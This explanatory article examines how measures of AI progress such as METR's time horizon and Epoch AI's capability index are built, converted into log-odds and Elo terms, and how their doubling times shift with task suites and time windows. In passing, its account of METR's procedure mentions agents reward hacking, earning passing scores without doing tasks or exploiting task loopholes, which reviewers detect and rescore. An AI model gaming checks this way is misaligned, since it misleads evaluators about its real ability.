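# Do Different Measures of AI Capability Agree on How Fast AI Is Improving?

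## Rates of progress and the scales behind them

Researchers report AI progress in several units, most of them based on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks it solves. Many newer benchmarks test AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor, while older benchmarks required a single answer. Most attention goes to frontier models, those among the most capable available when they were released, because the pace of AI progress normally means the trend in these models' results over time.

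The two most quoted trend lines track the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the METR time horizon. The ECI, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. The time horizon, from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, expresses ability as a length of task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures that length by how long human experts take, so a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. Nearly all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs, and agents typically finish several times faster than people do.

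These two measures cover largely the same models, but their curves have different shapes when plotted against release date. The index rises in a nearly straight line. On the scale in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Time horizons stay near the bottom of the chart for years and then rise steeply, from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and roughly 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

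### Logarithmic axes and doubling times

Much of the contrast comes from the vertical axis. Each equal step up an ordinary axis adds the same amount (one hour, two, three), while each step up a logarithmic axis multiplies by the same factor (one hour, two, four, eight). A quantity that doubles at regular intervals therefore curves upward on an ordinary axis but forms a straight line on a logarithmic one. METR's usual chart is logarithmic, so a straight line on it means exponential growth, as the newsletter Understanding AI notes.

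The doubling time describes the slope of that line. A quantity that doubles every T months doubles 12/T times a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year. For time horizons from GPT-2 onward, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days, which it rounds to seven months. Seven months gives 2^(12/7), or about 3.3 times a year, while the unrounded 196 days gives 3.64. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report a much shorter doubling time of 3.6 months in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. That gives 2^(12/3.6), or about 10 times a year. After two years, the seven-month rate multiplies the starting value by about 11 and the 3.6-month rate by about 100.

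The second rate can correctly be called 1.9 times as fast as the first, based on the slopes on the logarithmic axis (7/3.6), or about three times as fast, based on the yearly factors (10 against 3.3).

Multiplying every measurement by the same constant does not change the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger human testers, however, the error would grow with task difficulty and distort the doubling time too. ErnestScribbler could not check for that without more data from METR.

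### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Measurement scales differ in which comparisons they allow. An ordinal scale gives only order. For example, finishing places in a race show that the winner beat the runner-up, but not whether by a second or an hour. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences mean equal amounts. Warming from 10°C to 20°C is the same change as warming from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is only the freezing point of water. A ratio scale also has a true zero, which makes ratios meaningful. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, 10°C and 20°C are about 283 K and 293 K, so the warmer temperature is about 3.5% hotter.

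"Model B is better than model A" requires only an ordering. "Progress was faster this year than last" compares two differences, so it requires an interval scale, and "twice as capable" requires a ratio scale. The ECI has no true zero, and Epoch AI chose its numbering for convenience, so GPT-5's score of 150 does not mean it is 15% more capable than a model that scores 130. Time horizons, read as durations, are on a ratio scale, since two hours is twice one hour, but this does not show that a model with a two-hour horizon is twice as capable as one with a one-hour horizon.

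Chess shows how far the choice of scale can change the story. Chess players get Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Suppose an engine gains 100 points a year on an opponent that never improves, and ignore draws:

| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
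| 3 | 300 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The engine improves linearly in Elo, exponentially in its odds of winning, and at a slowing rate in its chance of winning. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses chess to make the same point about AI generally, that whether progress is exponential depends on the scale as well as the system. Papers have contrasted chess, where progress looks linear, with fields where it looks exponential. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, and on that measure chess engines have improved exponentially all along.

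### The argument that no scale will do

Critics of the popular charts have turned this into a general argument against claims about the speed of AI progress. It has four premises:

1. A claim about speed compares gains. To call 2025 faster than 2023 is to hold that the gain in 2025 was larger, and only an interval scale lets anyone compare gains.
2. The scale in question has to be a scale of capability. Marks in an exam form a perfectly good scale of marks, but the step from 50 to 60 may take a weekend's revision and the step from 90 to 100 several years.
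3. Existing measures are good evidence of order and poor evidence of spacing. A model that scores higher on a wide range of tests is very probably the better model, even if each test relates only loosely to what people care about. Getting the gaps right demands a much tighter link, and nobody has demonstrated one.
4. Any stretching of the scale that keeps the models in order therefore fits the evidence about equally well, and some stretchings turn a straight line into an exponential.

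It follows that claims about speed rest partly on convention.

The argument depends most on its third premise, and there is evidence for it. In the ECI, the spacing between models depends on an assumed curve linking capability to benchmark scores, and a different curve would space them differently. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Instead of assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the human time it takes, the paper estimates the relation from the data. The estimated relation is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than a jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

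Raw hours are a worse scale of capability. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If minutes measured capability directly, the 426-minute gain between them would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Part of this odd result is noise, since METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Understanding AI points out. But most of it would remain even with a better measurement, because any quantity that more than doubles in one step produces the same result. On a logarithmic scale, the step is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 6 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, which is far easier to believe. However, employers pay for labour by the hour, so someone who cares about the economic value of AI might reasonably prefer raw hours.

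The choice of scale matters in practice because companies have begun to write claims about speed into their rules. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes one threshold in the safety policy of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic reaches it when overall capabilities progress, plausibly because of AI's own contribution to research, is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra, who works at METR, believes Anthropic has already crossed it. But the threshold has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale. If a time horizon steadily doubles every seven months, progress measured in hours gained per year also doubles every seven months and repeatedly passes the "twice as fast" mark, while progress measured in doublings per year stays constant and never passes it.

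Still, this argument has limits. The claim that time horizons on METR's tasks double every seven months is true or false whatever one thinks of capability in general. The people who fit these scales also don't assume the shape of the trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind the ECI, found a linear rise over time although its fitting procedure uses no dates, and Nguyen and Fithian note that time horizons are also estimated without release dates. A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that a straight line on these scales means capability itself is rising at a steady rate.

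Some claims also hold when the scale changes. Ord shows that if a measure were to grow without limit by some finite date, its logarithm would do so by the same date. But this isn't true of every pair of scales. An AI's average time between mistakes goes to infinity when its accuracy reaches 100%, while accuracy itself stays finite. Ord thinks the time horizon behaves somewhat like the average time between mistakes.

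### What thermometers suggest

Temperature measurement once had the same problem. Early thermometers used the expansion of a liquid, and because mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, two thermometers that agreed at the fixed points could disagree in between. Finding out which liquid expanded evenly required a thermometer already known to be accurate. In *Inventing Temperature*, the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how physicists dealt with this circularity. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another and distrusted any type whose thermometers disagreed. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular substance. Physicists used better instruments to test the theory and used the theory to correct the instruments.

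A scale can begin as a convention and have its intervals justified later, and anyone who had declared temperature immeasurable in 1800 would have been wrong. This is a good reason for sceptics to be patient, but it does not justify the present AI numbers. Thermometric liquids all expand almost evenly and differ by small corrections, whereas the ECI and raw time horizons follow curves of different shapes. AI also has no fixed points like the freezing and boiling points of water. And people choose new benchmarks with current models in mind, keeping those that separate one frontier model from the next, so the instrument changes along with what it measures. No theory yet provides a scale for capability as Thomson's did for temperature. Regnault's method of comparing instruments to find where they disagree needs no theory and can be used now.

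### Four kinds of agreement

Two measures of AI capability can agree in four different ways, and they can pass on one and fail on another.

Measures of AI capability can agree by ranking models in the same order. This is the weakest form of agreement, since it needs only ordinal scales. Disagreement about order would be serious, because if one measure puts model A ahead and another puts model B ahead, at least one of them is noisy or they measure different abilities.

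Two measures may have a stable conversion rate, so that a given change in one always matches the same change in the other. A change of one degree Celsius, for example, is a change of 1.8 degrees Fahrenheit at any temperature. For AI, the rate would be the number of index points per doubling of the time horizon, and it would have to be the same for weak and strong models, and for old and new ones. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is a reason to doubt that the rate is stable at the lower end. This is the most demanding kind of agreement, because measures with a stable rate must also rank models alike and change pace together, while measures that do those things may still lack a stable rate. Even a stable rate would not prove that either scale is right, since both could have the same errors, as two thermometers filled with the same liquid do.

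Different measures may show changes of pace on the same dates, and the sceptical argument is weaker here. If the slope of a curve suddenly doubles, it still doubles at the same moment after any smooth stretching of the scale, because the stretching multiplies the slopes just before and just after by the same number. Smooth stretching can, however, create or hide a gradual speed-up over several years, and a scale with a kink of its own can show a sudden change that never happened in the models. Epoch AI found that the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks all sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. A fourth measure, from a set of programming tests called WeirdML, showed no change. A newer disagreement involves perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text.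 According to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), OpenAI's perplexity data break their earlier trend while the ECI and a second index, MCI, do not. In a research note of 5 December 2026, METR hypothesised that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use additional output.

Finally, the measures may give the same forecasts, meaning that forecasters who extend each trend to the level that represents some future ability get the same date. Measures that agree about the past may still give different forecasts, because forecasters have to choose a curve to extend as well as a unit. METR found that an exponential fitted time horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date), but that result doesn't show which curve the next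 few years will follow. Forecasters also have to choose the level that counts as having the ability, and there is no agreed way to translate "can do the work of an AI researcher" into index points or hours.

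## Log-odds as the common scale of Elo ratings, test scores and time horizons

The statistics behind Elo ratings, test scores and time horizons all use the same equation, so that equation is an obvious place to look for a stable conversion rate between them. It subtracts one number from another and uses an S-shaped curve to turn the difference into a chance of success.

The difference comes in units called logits. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. The logit, or log-odds, is the natural logarithm of the odds. A 50% chance is 0 logits, 73% is 1, 88% is 2 and 12% is −2. The S-shaped curve, known as the logistic curve, reverses the calculation:

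chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−logits))

### Bradley–Terry strengths and Elo ratings

The Bradley–Terry model ranks competitors from the results of their matches. It gives each competitor a positive number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

chance that A beats B = a / (a + b)

In an analogy that *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) credits to Ord, each player puts one ticket into a hat per unit of strength, and a single draw picks the winner. A player with three tickets against an opponent's one has odds of 3 to 1 and wins 75% of the time. If the players have a and b tickets, the first player's odds of winning are a to b, so the log-odds are ln a − ln b, a difference between two numbers, one for each player.

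An Elo rating is this log-strength on a stretched ruler:

rating = constant + (400 / ln 10) × ln(strength)

One logit is 400 / ln 10, or about 174, Elo points. A lead of 100 Elo points is therefore 0.58 logits, which gives a 64% chance of winning. The constant added to every rating has no effect on predictions. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which ranks AI models by making the things they build compete, uses 1000, while *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), which ranks language models from judges' verdicts on pairs of answers, uses 1500. Ord, commenting on the forum post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, calls the base-10 logarithm, the 400 and the added constant arbitrary, and would rather have left the strengths unconverted.

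Nobody observes strengths directly, so a computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded wins and losses most probable, counting a draw as half a win for each side. The search usually includes a mild penalty on extreme values, because otherwise the best-fitting strength for a competitor that won every match would be infinite.

### Test questions as opponents

A test question can take the place of the opponent. In the one-parameter model, which usually carries the name of Georg Rasch, each test-taker has an ability and each question has a difficulty, both in logits:

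log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a person on one side and a question on the other. Suppose a test-taker improves from an ability of 1 to an ability of 2:

| Difficulty of question | Chance before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 88% | 15 | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 73% | 23 | 1 |
| 3 | 12% | 27% | 15 | 1 |

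A given rise in Rasch ability adds the same number of logits on every question, though the gain in percentage points varies. Rasch abilities therefore form an interval scale for the log-odds of answering correctly. Like exam marks, they don't necessarily form one for the underlying ability.

Real questions also differ in how sharply they separate strong test-takers from weak ones. A badly worded question may trip up both at similar rates. The two-parameter model allows for this by giving each question a discrimination:

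log-odds of a correct answer = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

On a question with a discrimination of 2, one more unit of ability raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 2 logits, or 347 Elo points. On a question with a discrimination of 0.5, it raises them by half a logit, or 87 points. The change in log-odds per unit of ability therefore depends on the question, whereas in the Rasch model it is the same for every question. Epoch AI's index uses this two-parameter form, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions.

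### Task length as difficulty

METR's time-horizon curve uses human working time as its measure of difficulty. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian, METR's original method assumes for each AI that

log-odds of success = α − β × log2(task length)

With lengths in minutes, α is the AI's log-odds on a one-minute task, and β is the number of logits it loses each time the task doubles in length. The 50% time horizon h is the length at which the log-odds are zero, so log2(h) = α/β. Putting that back into the equation gives

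log-odds of success = β × (log2(h) − log2(task length))

which is the two-parameter model again. The logarithm of the horizon is the ability, the logarithm of the task length is the difficulty, and β is the discrimination. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* lists values of α and β that come from running METR's code. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet they are 4.13 and 0.70, so log2(h) is 5.9 and the horizon is about an hour. For GPT-2 they are −2.29 and 0.49, which gives a horizon of about two seconds.

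All the formulas fit in one table:

| Model | Log-odds of success |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | ln(strength of A) − ln(strength of B) |
| Elo | (rating of A − rating of B) / 174 |
| Rasch | ability − difficulty |
| Two-parameter | discrimination × (ability − difficulty) |
| Time horizon | β × (log2 of horizon − log2 of task length) |

The reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* points out that METR's method, unusually, gives each AI its own discrimination parameter, β, whereas exam scoring gives one to each question. METR's curve also treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard.

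### GPT-5 as a worked example

METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, and its 80% horizon at release was 25 minutes, according to tdko, in *tdko's Shortform*. These two numbers are enough to recover β:

1. 137 minutes divided by 25 minutes is 5.48, and log2(5.48) is 2.45, so the two horizons are 2.45 doublings apart.
2. A 50% chance is 0 logits and an 80% chance is ln 4, or 1.39, so they are 1.39 logits apart.
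3. 1.39 / 2.45 gives 0.565 logits per doubling.
4. 0.565 × 174 gives 98 Elo points per doubling.

Doubling the length of a task therefore lowers GPT-5's odds of success by about as much as facing an opponent rated 100 points higher lowers a chess player's odds. METR later reported an 80% horizon of 26 minutes for GPT-5, which changes the estimate from 98 to 100 points. In the same report, METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 30 minutes, which gives 99 points.

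GPT-5's whole curve then looks like this:

| Task length | Logits | Chance of success | Elo-like lead over the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 min | 1.70 | 84% | 294 |
| 34 min | 1.13 | 76% | 196 |
| 1 h 9 min | 0.57 | 64% | 98 |
| 2 h 17 min | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 h 34 min | −0.57 | 36% | −98 |
| 9 h 8 min | −1.13 | 24% | −196 |

An AI with the same β and twice the horizon would do as well on each task as GPT-5 does on a task half as long. How impressive that is depends on whether one cares about the success rate at a fixed task length or the task length at a fixed success rate. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use coding agents. The first checks the work at fixed intervals and wants fewer errors in each, while the second wants to hand over the longest task that still has a tolerable error rate. If the first engineer checks every 17 minutes, two doublings of the horizon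 raise the success rate from 84% to 91% and then to 94%. For the second engineer, each doubling adds twice as many hours as the one before.

METR (2026) warns that the 20%, 50% and 80% horizons all come from one curve with two parameters, so an AI that gets better at its hardest tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore not an independent measurement, and the conversion only recovers the β that METR already fitted.

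The figure of 100 points per doubling is uncertain because the confidence intervals for GPT-5 were wide, at 1 to 4.5 hours for the 50% time horizon and 8 to 65 minutes for the 80% horizon. Pairing the two lower ends gives 83 points per doubling and pairing the two upper ends gives 117, though this is only a rough range, not a proper confidence interval. The 14 older AI models in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* have β values from 0.49 to 0.78, or 85 to 136 points per doubling, and their median of 0.565 is the same as GPT-5's value.

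That post also proposes a theoretical value for β, based on the idea that a longer task is more likely to contain one especially hard step. Suppose the task draws a batch of random numbers in proportion to its length, the AI draws a batch in proportion to its ability, and the AI succeeds if it holds the highest number. Every number is equally likely to be the highest, so the AI's chance of success is its share of all the numbers drawn, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Doubling the task's length doubles its batch and halves the AI's odds of success, which lowers the log-odds by ln 2, or 0.69 logits. That is 120 Elo points, or the difference between winning half the time and winning two-thirds of the time. Most of the measured values are a little lower, which is consistent with the post's prediction that errors in the human times would flatten the curve.

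The 100 points are a lead over a task drawn from METR's pool, and against any single task the success curve is probably steeper. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest, so its 50% success rate is mostly an average over tasks it can do and tasks it can't. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. It puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty and at under one minute for a task picked at random, whereas METR's figure was about 15 minutes. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own similar model gave 80% horizons about twice METR's. He suspects that much of the disagreement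 comes from tasks whose human completion times are guesses.

### What breaks the conversion

Unequal discrimination is the most serious problem for the common scale, as Claude Opus 4.6 shows. Its 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and 80% horizon of about 70 minutes are 3.4 doublings apart, so a doubling of task length corresponds to only 72 Elo points on its curve. The curve is this flat partly because Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very short tasks. A steeper logistic curve would predict near-certain success on those tasks, so the fit flattens to account for the failures. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) edited the data so that Opus 4.6 solved every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the edited results were strictly better, and its 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. A doubling would then correspond to more than 110 points.

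The same note also fits a version with one β shared by all the AIs, which best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. It gives Opus 4.6 horizons of roughly 8 hours 20 minutes and 1 hour 35 minutes, and a doubling is again worth about 100 points. This is decent evidence that 100 is the better figure and that much of the variation in β between models is noise. But β can still differ between tests, and a doubling would be worth more points on tasks that separate strong from weak models more sharply.

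Elo ratings also depend on the opponents. *ArtifactArena* sets the average rating to exactly 1000 in every fit, so if a batch of strong new models joins, the other models' ratings fall even though none of them has got worse. Differences between ratings avoid this problem, but they are still affected by luck. If a coin toss decided half of all matches, a player with a 400-point lead would win 70% of matches instead of 91%, and the lead would shrink to about 150 points. No lead could exceed 191 points, because even a perfect player would lose a quarter of the matches. AI ratings based on human votes have a similar problem because voters' tastes vary, so 100 points there need not match 100 points against METR's tasks.

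The scale also depends on the choice of curve, because other S-shaped curves space the same percentages differently. One alternative METR tried, the Cauchy curve, has much thicker tails and so allows for occasional failures on easy tasks. The step from 80% to 95% is 1.1 times as large as the step from 50% to 80% on the logistic curve, but 3.6 times as large on the Cauchy curve. METR's data don't completely determine which curve is right, because a Weibull curve and a simple local average predicted the held-out tasks about as well as METR's standard logistic did. Reasonable choices of curve changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

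Guessing inflates low scores on multiple-choice tests. With four options per question, a model that knows nothing scores 25%, while the logistic curve puts very weak models near zero. If a model improves from 40% to 90% on such a test, the raw scores give a gain of 2.6 logits, or 452 Elo points. Correcting for guessing changes the scores to 20% and 87%, and the gain to 3.3 logits, or 566 points. Raw scores therefore understate progress, especially among the weakest models. METR's tasks mostly avoid this problem because an agent can rarely guess its way to a working program.

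Within one test, log-odds can still rise linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon. If the tasks stay the same, the logistic curve fits and all the models share one β, each doubling of the horizon adds the same number of logits on every task in the suite. Each logit is 174 Elo-like points, so METR's long-run pace of one doubling every seven months comes to about 170 points a year against METR's tasks. The number may be different on other tests, and the relation between two tests may not be a straight line.

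### Why raw scores track the time horizon

METR's suite also allows a much cruder conversion. Across the AIs METR has tested, each doubling of the 50% horizon goes with a rise of about 6 percentage points in raw score (the share of the suite's tasks that the AI completes).

METR's tasks range in length from one second to just under 30 hours, a span of nearly 17 doublings. If they were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, each doubling would contain about 6% of the tasks. When an AI's time horizon doubles, its success curve shifts by one doubling, so its average success rate would rise by about 6 percentage points. The steepness of the curve hardly affects this gain, because a steeper curve means larger gains on fewer tasks.

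The other reason is that every AI attempts essentially the whole suite. In the Rasch model, only two terms of the log-likelihood of a set of results (the logarithm of how probable the model makes them) involve the test-taker's ability. One is the ability multiplied by the number of questions answered correctly. The other depends on the ability and the question difficulties, but not on which questions the test-taker got right. Two test-takers with the same total on the same test therefore get the same ability estimate, even if one of them missed the easy questions and solved the hard ones. METR's method differs slightly, since it gives each AI its own β and gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, but the total still mostly determines the estimate. When AIs have taken different sets of tests, as in Epoch AI's index, their raw totals are not comparable, and the statistical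 model is needed to compare them.

A steady rise in raw score appears as an exponential rise in hours because the ability in METR's curve is the logarithm of the horizon, but this also depends on METR's choice of tasks. If METR had spaced them evenly in hours from zero to 30, 6 more points of score would add a little under two hours to the horizon instead of doubling it. On the real suite, the relation between score and the logarithm of the horizon isn't perfectly straight. It bends at a score of about 25%, between a set of very short tasks and the longer ones. Each doubling must also add fewer points near the top, where part of an AI's success curve lies beyond the longest task. For Opus 4.6, a further doubling would add only about 4 points.

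The forum post *How to game the METR plot* goes too far when it argues that, once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the trend. Solving one more of the 228 tasks raises the score by 0.4 percentage points and lengthens the horizon by about 5%, which is two weeks' progress if the horizon doubles every seven months. A model released seven months after the last one has to solve about 14 more tasks to stay on that trend. The logistic curve and the spacing of the tasks explain why steady gains in score look exponential in hours, but not why the gains in score are steady.

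## Time horizons and their doubling time

METR's published doubling times for the time horizon range from 89 to 196 days. Most of that spread comes from which models METR includes and which tasks it tests them on. The procedure has hardly changed since METR introduced it in March 2025.

### From timed tasks to a trend line

For the suite it used through most of 2026, METR combined two collections of research and engineering problems, RE-Bench and HCAST, with a separate set of short software tasks, for a total of 228 tasks. A typical task is a written instruction to implement a function or train a classifier, and a program checks the result. METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks. They get roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish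 as fast as they can.

Each task usually gets about four human attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two hours (the square root of 1 × 4) rather than two and a half. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR has no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead.

AI agents then try the same tasks. METR connects each model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and returns their results, and tunes the setup on a small separate set of tasks so that faults in it aren't mistaken for a lack of ability. Each agent attempts every task six times independently, with limits on time and on how much text it can process. Software and human reviewers look for reward hacks, runs where the agent got a passing score without doing the task, and METR rescores them where necessary.

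METR next fits the logistic curve from the previous section to each model's results. Because some tasks are near-variants of each other, it gives less weight to tasks from large families, so a family of nine related tasks counts as much as three unrelated ones. METR then reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the curve. It does not publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

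METR uses release dates only in the last step. It takes the models that were at the frontier when they came out, plots the logarithm of each one's horizon against its release date, and fits a straight line. The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

### What the number does not mean

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. That figure refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. Agents finish sooner than people largely because they take fewer actions and often write a program in one go.

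METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. The long tasks METR is interested in are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

METR's human testers are also new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Somebody who already knows the code would often need less time, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of an experienced employee's work. Unlike most jobs, the tasks have precise instructions and a score that a computer can calculate. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people grade the work as a whole, and that horizons in other fields can differ greatly from those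 in software.

For now, the doubling time mainly describes progress on work that a computer can check, though METR has begun to test messier work. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

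### The effect of the time window

METR's March 2025 paper gave the best-known estimate, a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, the paper also mentioned a possible doubling time of three to five months from 2024 onward, based on only six data points. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025 up to that point, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically.

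In January 2026, METR replaced its 170-task suite with the 228-task suite and calculated the trend on both. The numbers in brackets are yearly growth factors.

| Models included | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days (3.6×) | 196 days (3.6×), using old-suite results for models before 2023 |
| 2023 onward | 165 days (4.6×) | 131 days (6.9×) |
| 2024 onward | 109 days (10×) | 89 days (17×) |

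The tasks are the same throughout the old-suite column, so differences within it reflect only the time window. Leaving out models from before 2024 cuts the doubling time by 44%, from 196 to 109 days. Changing the tasks has a smaller effect. The new suite gives a doubling time 21% shorter than the old one for models since 2023, and 19% shorter for models since 2024. These comparisons don't completely isolate the effect of the tasks, because METR measured only 14 models on the new suite, against 33 on the old one.

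A steady exponential would give about the same doubling time in every window, so the falling doubling times suggest that the line bends upward or has a break. But the evidence on the shape of the curve is weak. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable curves to the new-suite data, and all four fit the past equally well but give very different forecasts. Short windows also depend heavily on the models at either end. METR's 109 days for 2024 onward is shorter than both of ryan_greenblatt's figures, for 2024 and for 2025, although it covers both years on the same suite. This is probably partly because METR's window includes Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 with a horizon far above its predecessors'.

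Forecasts depend heavily on the period used to estimate the doubling time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a January 2026 forecast that started from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. The long-run rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised the median guess to 24 hours in case the recent pace was faster. Starting from the same five hours, a doubling time of 131 days gives about 42 hours by the end of the year, and 89 days gives about 114. Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours in February, and by then Cotra already thought the forecast was much too conservative.

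### The effect of the tasks

METR added 73 tasks to the old suite, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the tasks it removed or revised had confusing instructions, a faulty scoring program or a loophole that agents could exploit. It also increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

The new suite lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. (The 2 hours 17 minutes that people usually quote for GPT-5 is the old-suite figure.) These two models are enough to show how the trend changed:

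1. On the old suite, GPT-5's horizon is 26 times GPT-4's, which is 4.7 doublings.
2. On the new suite it is 61 times GPT-4's, which is 5.9 doublings.
3. The two models came out 877 days apart, so a line through just these two points has a doubling time of 187 days on the old suite and 148 on the new one.

METR's own lines use more models and come out steeper, but the proportional change is almost the same.

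METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid on the new suite, but 20% is the fall in the doubling time. The number of doublings per year is 26% higher, at 2.8 instead of 2.2.

Neither suite gives the true rate. METR thinks that the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that the trend on them is therefore a slightly different quantity. It considers the new suite an improvement but admits that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks. The 95% confidence intervals for the two doubling times since 2023 overlap (107 to 161 days on the new suite, 129 to 211 on the old). This overlap is weaker evidence that the doubling times agree than it seems, because METR's intervals account for drawing a completely fresh set of tasks, while the two suites share most of their tasks.

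METR also changed the software that runs the tests, which could have explained some of the shift. To check, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in the old system and 6.0 in the new one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different success rates, and both did better in the old system. On the new tasks, three models had nearly the same horizons in both systems. Most of the shift therefore came from the change in tasks and from random variation between runs.

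In March, METR (2026) made a smaller revision to correct a mistake with regularization, the mild penalty that keeps a fitting procedure away from extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. A 20% cut is a third of a doubling. If it applied in full to the newest model and not at all to GPT-4, it would lower the slope of a trend of about six and a half doublings since 2023 by 5%.

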